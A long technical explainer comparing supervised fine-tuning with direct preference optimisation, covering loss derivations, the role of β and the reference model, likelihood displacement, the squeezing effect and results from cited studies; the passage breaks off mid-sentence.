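# How supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation differ in what they change in a language model

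## What the two methods are and what each is given

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways to further train a language model that can already write fluent text. SFT takes example answers and raises the probability that the model will produce them. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled better than the other, and raises the model's odds of producing the better one over the worse one, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Developers of chat assistants often run SFT first and then DPO.

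When an SFT-trained model and a DPO-trained model turn out differently, the cause may be the method, the data or both, because the two methods use different kinds of records. The records are simple, so this section describes them before the mathematics.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It learns to do this in pre-training, where it repeatedly predicts the next token across a large text collection, and training adjusts its parameters (the learned numerical weights) to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). To generate text, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

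The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this definition. As an invented example, suppose the prompt is "What color is the sky?" and the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8, then "blue" 0.6, then the full stop 0.9. The answer "It is blue." has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.216. If "green" has a probability of 0.02 in the place of "blue" and the rest stays the same, "It is green." has a probability of 0.0072, so the blue answer is thirty times as likely. Long answers have very small probabilities. Two hundred tokens at 0.8 each multiply to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

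The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one. When training raises the probability of one answer, the total probability of all the others falls by the same amount. Those others include answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

Fine-tuning continues adjusting the parameters on a smaller, more targeted dataset. The same parameters serve every prompt, so a step that makes "blue" more likely after the sky question also shifts, usually slightly, how the model responds to other questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how large the total effect can be by giving two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pre-trained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B names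 Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Tülu 3 had gone through several kinds of further training, so the example illustrates fine-tuning in general, and the difference can't be attributed to SFT or DPO alone.

SFT and DPO can each use full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, write the new weight matrix as W₀ + (α/r)BA, where W₀ is the frozen matrix, A and B are two thin learned matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α is a scaling factor. For a 768 × 768 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 values and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 12,288, about 2 per cent as many.

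### One prompt, two records

The sky question comes from Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the data that TRL, a widely used open software library for fine-tuning, accepts. The guide includes an SFT record and a preference pair for the same prompt:

| Field | SFT record | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What color is the sky? | What color is the sky? |
| Completion | It is blue. | |
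| Chosen | | It is blue. |
| Rejected | | It is green. |

The SFT record contains a target answer, and training pushes the model towards its exact wording, one token at a time. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page, the software by default counts errors only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. The record does not distinguish among the answers it leaves out, such as "It is green.", "It is azure." and a refusal to discuss the sky.

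The preference pair records only that blue is a better answer than green, which is a weaker claim than that "It is blue." is a good answer, let alone the only one. If the annotators had been choosing between "It is green." and "It is plaid.", they would have chosen green. Both answers in the pair open with "It is", so the pair carries no information about how an answer should open, whereas the SFT record supplies a target for those words too. Lambert similarly says that SFT updates the model token by token towards a specific response, while learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes DPO, works on whole responses and indicates which kind is better and which kind to avoid.

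Deleting the rejected answer and renaming the chosen one turns a preference pair into an SFT record, and Hugging Face provides instructions for this. The guide lists no conversion in the opposite direction, which would require someone to supply a second answer and judge which of the two is better.

Removing the rejected answers from the preference data leaves a common baseline for DPO, which is SFT on the chosen answers. Both methods then see the same prompts and preferred answers, but only DPO sees the rejected ones, and this difference can decide the result. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, found that SFT on the chosen answers lowered every evaluation score. It reports strong gains in mathematics and code from DPO when the same chosen answers were paired with answers from a much weaker model.

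### Where DPO came from

DPO was designed to shorten an existing procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual RLHF procedure in three phases. First, developers run SFT on high-quality examples. Next, the resulting model writes pairs of answers, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences as a score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

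This approach is attractive because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, but it takes more computation than SFT. Türkoğlu reports that for the largest models in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning phase took 60, both small compared with the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Developers also have to keep several networks running and generate new text throughout training.

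Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward could be expressed through the language model's own probabilities, so a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs could replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. They tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's did so about 57 per cent of the time.

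In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models called "aligned" had only had SFT. People took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 were among the models that followed.

DPO was designed as an alternative to reinforcement learning, normally run after an SFT stage. A study that treats SFT and DPO as alternatives therefore compares two methods designed to run in sequence.

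### The reference model, β and the source of the answers

The frozen copy in DPO is called the reference model. By default, it is the model as it stood just before DPO began, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *DPO Trainer*. That is usually the SFT model. In the sky example, the model starts with odds of thirty to one in favour of blue, and DPO measures only how far the odds move from there.

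β (beta) is the setting for how strongly DPO holds the model to the reference. With a large β the model barely moves, as Lambert puts it, and with a small β it can move freely, perhaps further than is good for it. The label can mislead. Hugging Face describes β as the strength of the preference signal, which a newcomer could easily take to mean that a larger value brings a larger change. In the standard objective it brings a smaller one.

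The usual measure of distance from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over answers drawn from the trained model. It equals zero only when the two distributions match. If a prompt had just two possible answers and training moved their probabilities from 50 per cent each to 90 and 10 per cent, the KL divergence would be about 0.37. RLHF explicitly penalises this divergence. DPO's loss never computes it over the full range of answers. Its constraint is implicit, as Liu and colleagues note, and enters through the reference model's probabilities for the two answers in each pair.

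The source of those two answers also matters. On-policy answers are sampled from the model being trained, which is called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. Off-policy answers come from anywhere else, such as people, other models or an old public dataset. The recipe in Rafailov and colleagues begins on-policy, by sampling both answers from the reference model, but they expected practitioners to prefer reusing public datasets, as they did in their own experiments. Their summarisation pairs came from a different SFT model trained in a similar way, and their dialogue pairs came from a large model that they could not identify. Even pairs that start on-policy become off-policy as the model changes, because DPO does not generate new answers during training. The distinction also applies to SFT, where human-written examples are off-policy and answers that the model generated and a filter kept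 are on-policy.

### The runs that studies compare

Experiments on the two methods draw on three versions of the training run, called arms: SFT only, DPO only, and SFT then DPO. Feng and Yang used all three to train GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The best accuracy on held-out development data was 89.87 per cent for SFT only, 89.46 for DPO only and 90.05 for SFT then DPO. Because they ran each arm only once, they report these small differences without claiming statistical significance.

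The paper attributes the near tie to the makeup of the preference pairs, each of which contained the correct label and the incorrect one. With only two labels available, naming the right one also identifies the wrong one, so the rejected label gave DPO no information that SFT lacked. This is limited evidence, because the model is tiny and the DPO loss, as written in the paper, omits the reference model. In the same experiments, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affected accuracy more than the choice between SFT and DPO. LoRA gave 87.70 per cent with SFT and 88.48 per cent with DPO added.

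*From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) also includes all three arms, for models that predict whether a particular user would play or skip a recommended item. It describes SFT followed by DPO as a common industry recipe, in which SFT establishes the format and vocabulary and DPO then sharpens the decisions. Other studies have fewer arms. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a baseline model with SFT only and with SFT then DPO, and describes the improvement from adding DPO as "directional but statistically inconclusive". This comparison tests what a round of DPO adds to a model that has already had SFT, but not how DPO would have differed from SFT on the same starting model. The extra round also adds data and training steps.

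A model described as trained with "DPO only" may already have had other fine-tuning after pre-training. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they made one by running SFT on the chosen answers, then applied DPO to it. Hugging Face illustrates DPO on Qwen3-0.6B, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

### Three senses of "what changes"

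A claim that SFT and DPO change a model differently may be about the probabilities of answers. A researcher can check such a claim by computing the probability the model gives a fixed answer before and after training. TRL records the average log-probability of chosen and rejected answers during a DPO run, and Hugging Face observes that the gap between them typically widens because the log-probability of rejected answers falls, while that of chosen answers contributes little. An SFT run uses no rejected answers, so its effect on them is unknown unless someone measures it separately.

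Other claims are about the model's internals. Researchers can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the weight update, ΔW, or compare activations, the intermediate values the network computes while it processes a text. Many claims, including most with practical stakes, are about behaviour: what the model writes when prompted, which requests it refuses, what opinions it expresses and how varied its answers are.

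Changes in a model's weights, token probabilities and outputs are not always reliable guides to one another. If training raises the probability of "blue" from 0.6 to 0.9 and the software always picks the most likely token, the output stays the same. Where two tokens were nearly tied, a shift of one percentage point can change the output. Changes in weights are an even less direct guide to behaviour, since full fine-tuning and LoRA can produce much the same answers through quite different updates. Two models that agree on every prompt in a test set may also disagree on prompts outside it.

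## The two objectives and what each rewards

SFT and DPO both adjust a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number calculated from the model's probabilities for the answers in the training data. The loss determines which changes in those probabilities count as an improvement. In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of that answer given the prompt, and π₀(y|x) is the reference model's. All logarithms are natural.

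### The SFT loss

For one example, the SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer. Over a dataset, with E standing for the average over its examples, it is

L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)]

An answer's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For "It is blue.", with the token probabilities used earlier, the sum is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.51 + 0.11, or 1.53. The loss would be zero only if the model gave that exact sentence a probability of one.

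A dataset can also contain different answers to the same prompt. Suppose 70 people out of 100 wrote "It is blue." and 30 wrote "It is azure." The loss is then lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This follows from an identity, in which p is the distribution of answers in the data and H(p) is its entropy, a measure of how varied they are:

−E[log π(y|x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

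Training can't change H(p), so minimising the SFT loss means minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model. Researchers call this the forward KL because it averages over the data, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the model's own answers. The forward KL becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to something the data contain, so SFT pushes the model to cover every answer in the dataset, including the bad ones. If 5 of the 100 people had written "It is green.", a perfectly fitted model would give that answer 5 per cent of the time.

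The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way. For SFT it is

∇L_SFT = −E[∇log π(y|x)]

Each step of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of a training answer, and the loss has no separate term for any other answer. At each position, the model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The SFT gradient raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. If the correct token, "blue", has a probability of 0.6 and "green" has a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.4 upwards on the score for "blue" and 0.02 downwards on the score for "green".

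### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the goal of the reinforcement learning phase in RLHF. Given a reward r(x,y) that scores each answer, that phase looks for the model that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over answers sampled from π and the second term is RLHF's penalty on distance from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. The next step is to define a new distribution that absorbs the reward:

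π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise can then be written as KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best model is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled.

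For example, a reference model might give three answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. If β is 1 and the reward is ln 6 for the first answer and zero for the others, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 1.20, 0.10 and 0.70. These add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 gives the optimal model's probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35.

With real text nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

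r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a reward 2 higher for y₁ gives 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the term β log Z(x), which is the same for both answers to a prompt, cancels.

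What remains contains only probabilities that software can compute. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer, y⁻ for the rejected one, and m for the margin between them:

m = log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]

L_DPO = −E[log σ(βm)]

β times each of the two logarithms is that answer's implicit reward. Like SFT, DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, but SFT maximises the probability of the answers, whereas DPO maximises the probability of the annotators' verdicts about them.

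Rafailov and colleagues also proved that writing the reward this way does not limit which preferences or optimal models it can represent. Reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal model, and each family of such functions includes one of the form β log(π/π₀). The proof does not establish how much a finite set of preference pairs reveals about the reward.

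### The weight on each pair and the role of β

The gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L_DPO = −β E[w · (∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x))], with w = σ(−βm)

The brackets contain the SFT gradient for the chosen answer minus the SFT gradient for the rejected answer. The weight w sets how strongly a pair counts. Before the first step, the trained model equals the reference, so m is zero and w is 0.5 for every pair, whichever answer the reference favours. The sky pair therefore starts at 0.5 even though the reference already favours blue by thirty to one. As training proceeds, w falls towards zero if the odds move towards the chosen answer and rises towards one if they move towards the rejected answer.

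DPO's gradient can fade while the chosen answer is still improbable, because it depends on how far the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have risen above the reference model's. SFT's gradient fades only as the probability of the training answer approaches one.

β determines how far is enough. For w to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the odds must grow by a factor of 9 when β is 1, by a factor of 81 when β is 0.5, and by about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. The last figure is less extreme than it looks, since over a 200-token answer it amounts to an average change of about 12 per cent per token. A small β thus keeps pressure on a pair long after a large β would have let it go, which is why models trained with a small β can travel further. The reference model contributes no gradient of its own. It affects DPO only through w.

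Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of DPO without the weight could make the language model degenerate. A plausible reason is that nothing then slows the fall in a rejected answer's log-probability, which has no lower limit. Even with the weight, training never quite stops separating the two answers if the pair has only one label, because a wider margin m always lowers the loss a little further. If annotators had split 75 to 25, the loss would be lowest at βm = ln 3, and a wider margin would raise it.

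### Two models with the same DPO loss

The margin compares two changes in probability, and very different changes can produce the same margin. In the table, the reference is the three-answer model from the derivation, the two policies are possible trained models, and "other" means every answer outside the pair.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Other | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | SFT loss on chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
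| Reference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.693 | 1.61 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.608 | 0.51 |
| Policy 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.608 | 2.12 |

Policy 1 triples the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. Policy 2 reduces the chosen answer's probability to 60% of its reference value and the rejected answer's to 10%. Both raise the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one from 2:1 to 12:1, so both have a margin of ln 6 and the same DPO loss. The SFT loss on the chosen answer is lower than the reference model's under policy 1 and higher under policy 2.

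An explicit penalty on distance from the reference would not favour policy 1 either, because its KL divergence from the reference is 0.38, compared with 0.10 for policy 2.

The two policies tie because the preference pair contains no information about "other". By the derivation, Policy 1 is optimal for a reward that scores "other" no higher than the rejected answer, and Policy 2 is optimal for one that scores "other" above the chosen answer. The pair fits both rewards equally well. Data that also compared "other" with one of the two answers would determine the ratios among all three probabilities, and therefore the probabilities themselves, since they add up to one, but real prompts have far more possible answers than any dataset can compare.

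Several papers have made the same point. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that the loss places only one constraint on two unknown probabilities, so both answers can gain probability or both can lose it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever the chosen answer's probability is. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that the loss doesn't directly constrain how probability spreads over other outputs. Chosen answers can therefore become less likely while the DPO loss improves, which is called likelihood displacement.

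Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, give a more extreme case. Their reference model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chosen, rejected and third answers. A model that assigns 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the DPO loss to zero, although the chosen answer has become less likely. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. They argue that the consequences depend on the task. If the chosen program passes every test, moving probability to another program cannot help. If the aim is fast code, the third program may be faster than anything the annotators saw, but nothing in the pair favours that outcome, so it depends on the model and the rest of the data.

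*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the problem "likelihood underdetermination" and attributes it to an oversimplified regulariser, the part of the objective that restrains the model. The full regulariser gives answers outside the data a fixed ratio to their reference probability, which then determines the probabilities of the answers in the data. Computing it exactly would require going through an impractically large set of answers, so the paper approximates it.

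### SFT as implicit reward learning

Some researchers have looked for conditions under which the two objectives agree. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive the SFT loss from the same reward problem that leads to DPO. They start with imitation learning, where the aim is to match an expert's behaviour. The expert here is whoever wrote the training answers, each decision is the choice of the next token given the text so far, and π₀ is the base model before SFT. They minimise

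D(μ_π ‖ μ_E) + β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where μ_π and μ_E are the distributions of such decisions for the model and the expert. D is an f-divergence, one of a family of distance measures, each built from a convex function f. Imitation learning traditionally includes a bonus for varied behaviour in place of the KL term. Wang and colleagues replaced it because spreading probability over the whole vocabulary could damage what the base model learned in pre-training.

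Each f has a companion function f*, its convex conjugate, which allows the divergence to be written as a maximum over a second function. Calling that function −r and swapping the order of minimising and maximising gives

−min over r of { E_expert[f*(−r)] + max over π of ( E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ) }

The inner maximisation is the starting point of the DPO derivation, with r as the reward. Its solution ties every reward to an optimal model:

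r = β log(π/π₀) + V(start) − V(end)

V is the value of a position in the text, meaning the reward still to come under the best policy, after subtracting the KL cost. The next choice is total variation as the divergence, with f*(t) = t. The whole problem then reduces to maximising the expert's average reward minus V(start). Substituting the expression for r cancels V(start) and leaves

E_expert[β log π(y|x) − β log π₀(y|x) − V(end)]

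The last two terms count as constants, so maximising this is the same as minimising the SFT loss.

The argument depends on replacing the variety bonus with the KL term, choosing total variation, and assuming that the starting model is optimal for the initial reward. It also has a gap, because the first part of the proof restricts r to the range where f* is defined (−½ to ½ for total variation), but the later part drops this restriction even though β log(π/π₀) can fall outside that range. Using f*(t) = t for every t corresponds to a different divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match exactly and infinite otherwise. The algebra still leads to SFT, but the divergence being minimised is no longer total variation.

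Any model that gives every answer some probability is optimal for the reward β log(π/π₀). This includes both policies in the table, but also a model trained on nonsense, so the result does not show that SFT and DPO do the same thing. SFT raises this implicit reward for the training answers, while DPO raises the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers.

In this derivation, log π₀ enters the SFT objective as an added constant with no gradient, so nothing in the loss holds the model near its starting point. This motivated trying smaller learning rates in SFT. With other divergences, the base model does affect the gradient. Under Pearson χ², for example, the objective becomes a − a²/4, where a is log(π/π₀) plus a value term. It peaks at a = 2 and then falls, so it does not reward raising a training answer's probability indefinitely.

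Wang and colleagues also tried to combine the two losses, with little success. When they alternated rounds of SFT and DPO, every return to SFT lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model. The largest drop was from 12.9 to 8.4 per cent. SFT and DPO used different datasets, which may partly explain the drops.

### When DPO approaches SFT on the chosen answers

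Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, connect the methods through the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, here p⁺ and p⁻. They assume that the two answers in a pair come independently from these distributions, and they don't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

π₀(y|x) · [p⁺(y|x)/p⁻(y|x)]^(1/β)

DPO raises the probability of answers that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected, while SFT on the chosen answers fits their distribution, p⁺. At their optima, both methods give the same distribution when β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, π₀, because the distribution of rejected answers, p⁻, then cancels π₀ in the DPO solution.

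Pan and colleagues note that practitioners often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, and at those values SFT and DPO lead to very different distributions. Suppose the chosen answers follow policy 1's distribution, which gives the first answer a probability of 0.60, and the rejected answers come from the reference in the table. SFT on the chosen answers also gives the first answer a probability of 0.60, as does DPO with β at 1. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability above 0.999.

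The picture changes if the rejected answers come from the model as it trains. Pan and colleagues analyse a form of online DPO, which generates answers during training, where the chosen answers stay fixed and each rejected answer is a new sample from the current model. They replace the weight σ(z) with its approximation near zero, ½ + z/4. With the constant ½ as the weight, the rejected answers have no effect on average, because the average of ∇log π over a model's own samples is zero: its probabilities always sum to one, so increases and decreases cancel. The chosen half remains, and the z/4 part contributes a KL term. The gradient is then approximately that of

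(β/2) · [L_SFT + (β/2) KL(π ‖ π₀)]

so this version of DPO is close to SFT on the chosen answers with a mild pull towards the reference. Setting p⁻ equal to the trained model in the earlier formula gives a similar answer. In the example with β at 0.1, training settles at 0.56 for the first answer, near SFT's 0.60.

The theorem requires fixed chosen answers, rejected answers that are independent and constantly renewed, and a small β. The approximation also requires β times the change in log-probability to be small, and long answers can violate this condition. If that product reaches 3, the approximate weight is 1.25, although a true weight can't exceed 1. Ordinary DPO doesn't meet the conditions, because its rejected answers stay fixed while the model changes. When annotators compare two samples and reject the worse one, the rejected answers aren't typical samples even at the start, so the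 cancellation is incomplete.

DPO has no direct signal to promote a good answer that the data omit. Another theorem in the paper makes a stronger claim, that a DPO step leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer never appears in the data. The proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's log-ratio separately. In a real model, the answers share parameters and their probabilities sum to one, so the probability of an absent answer can change. In the table, "other" went from 0.70 to 0.35 or 0.87 without appearing in a pair.

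### Experiments on chosen and rejected answers

Pan and colleagues tested these ideas on an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with SFT. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, two public datasets, and paired each prompt with five answers, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They ran DPO with β set to 0.1 and averaged the benchmark results over three runs.

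The quality of the chosen answer had a larger effect than that of the rejected answer. On UltraFeedback, when the rejected answer was always the worst one, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate (adjusted for answer length) rose from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent as the chosen answer improved from the second-lowest tier to the best. When the chosen answer was always the best one, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent across the tiers of rejected answer. The paper describes the improvement from better chosen answers as universal across benchmarks, but several scores fell at some steps. It also finds no steady trend for rejected answers, yet on UltraFeedback three of the five benchmark scores rose at every step as the rejected answers got worse.

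Improving the chosen answer while holding the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between them, so a further experiment separated the effect of chosen-answer quality from that of the gap. Better chosen answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gaps were similar. Widening the gap by swapping the rejected answers, with the chosen answers unchanged, added 0.8 and 1.4 points. The changes in quality and gap differed in size, but quality still had the larger effect per point of reward-model score, adding 2.3 to 4.0 points compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for the gap.

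The source of the answers also mattered. Replacing 10 per cent of the high-quality pairs with pairs that included an answer from the SFT model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, but lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen answers were of lower quality, the same replacement raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

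To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues compared SFT on the best answers with DPO on the same chosen answers and newly sampled rejected ones. The table compares the UltraFeedback results with those for ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

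| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, new rejected answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst answers rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT and DPO with new rejected answers score within two points of each other on every benchmark, as the theorem predicts. Similar scores don't establish that the models are alike in other respects, and the SFT run used twice the peak learning rate. The two DPO runs used the same loss and chosen answers but different rejected answers. Ordinary DPO, which used the worst answers as its rejected answers, scored 2.8 points higher than the other run on MMLU, 2.9 higher on IFEval and 4.2 higher on TruthfulQA, but 1.1 lower on AlpacaEval 2. Changing only the source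 of the rejected answers therefore removed most of ordinary DPO's lead over SFT on the first three benchmarks, so the rejected answers mattered more than the paper's emphasis on the quality of the chosen answers suggests.

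## How the probabilities of answers move during training

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and each step changes parameters that all answers share. Which answers gain or lose probability therefore depends on the network as well as on the loss.

### How one step spreads to other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe the effect of one gradient step as a product of three factors. When a model trains on one example, its log-probabilities on another change by approximately

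Δ log π ≈ −η · A · K · G

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. G is the gap between the model's probabilities and the training target, which shrinks as the model learns. K measures how similar the two examples are to the model, by comparing the parameter changes that would move their scores. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, subtracting the average change so that the probabilities still sum to one.

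In a simple case, a small network learns to classify handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for that image. It also raises the probability of "4" for images of 9s, which look similar, but barely changes it for images that look different.

In a language model, K depends on the answer as well as the prompt, so training on one answer also affects other answers to the same question. Ren and Sutherland measured this using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets and Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Every 25 updates, they computed the log-probabilities of several kinds of text as answers to 500 of the training prompts.

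During SFT on the chosen answers, the chosen answers' log-probability rose throughout. The model never trained on the rejected answers, on paraphrases of the chosen answers or on unrelated English sentences, yet their log-probabilities rose slightly at first and then fell. Early in training, the gap G is large, and it raises the probability of similar text along with the target's. As the gap closes, this effect weakens, and the chosen answer's growing share of the probability leaves less for everything else. The log-probability of randomly shuffled words, which have little in common with the target, fell from the start.

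Answers to other training prompts kept becoming more probable as responses to the wrong prompt, because the model was also training on them with their own prompts. Ren and Sutherland hypothesise that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. The measurements fit the hypothesis but don't confirm it, because they track the log-probability of a given text, and a very unlikely answer can become much more likely without the model ever producing it.

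Similarity in K also need not match similarity in meaning. Responses written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another regardless of topic, perhaps because they share habits of phrasing. The source of the training answers can therefore affect how much a training step on one answer changes the probabilities of others, with either method.

### The squeezing effect

For DPO, the formula has one term that pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and another that pushes the probability of the rejected answer down, each with its own K. The downward push has a side effect, absent in SFT, that Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

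The reference model in the earlier table gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.20, the rejected answer 0.10 and "other" 0.70, treated here as a single answer. If training only pushes the rejected answer down, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers that answer's score by 0.9, which is one minus its probability. The step raises each of the other scores by that answer's own probability, which is 0.2 for the chosen answer and 0.7 for "other". The probabilities are then about 0.14 for the chosen answer, 0.02 for the rejected answer and 0.83 for "other". The most likely answer, "other", has gained probability, and the chosen answer has lost some even though training didn't push it down directly.

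The effect is worse when the rejected answer is already unlikely, because that answer has almost no probability to lose and the leading answer's gain must come from the other answers. The downward push on the rejected answer also stays strong, since it scales with one minus the answer's probability, which is nearly one. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the rejected output loses probability and the most likely of the remaining outputs gains it. They expect the effect to be strong in off-policy DPO, where both answers are often improbable under the model.

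Their DPO runs were consistent with this. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell, but those of rejected answers fell faster, so the margin grew. Paraphrases of both also became less likely, and none of the response types they tracked became more likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen answer. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), the total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers from about −130 to −90.

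This measurement shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but it doesn't identify a particular answer that became more probable. The software picks the top token at each position given the chosen answer's text up to that point, so the model would not necessarily write those tokens in sequence. The software also picks them again at each measurement. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

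The proposed remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so that DPO has more probability to remove from them. During DPO, the most likely tokens then gained probability more slowly, and other answers lost it more slowly. Before DPO, the model trained on both answers won 47 per cent of comparisons against the ordinary pipeline, with either ChatGPT or Claude 3 as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude, and after six epochs it won 67 and 54 per cent. The extended SFT stage also trained the model on twice as many answers, which may explain part of the gain.

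### Why the chosen answer can fall

The example above left out half of the DPO step. Pulling the chosen answer up, as SFT would, changes the scores by +0.8 for the chosen answer, −0.1 for the rejected one and −0.7 for "other". Pushing the rejected answer down changes them by +0.2, −0.9 and +0.7. In total, the chosen score rises by 1, the rejected score falls by 1 and the score for "other" doesn't change, so the squeeze cancels out.

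The same cancellation happens whenever each answer has its own score, or logit, that training can adjust independently. If a small step raises the chosen score by s and lowers the rejected score by s, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by
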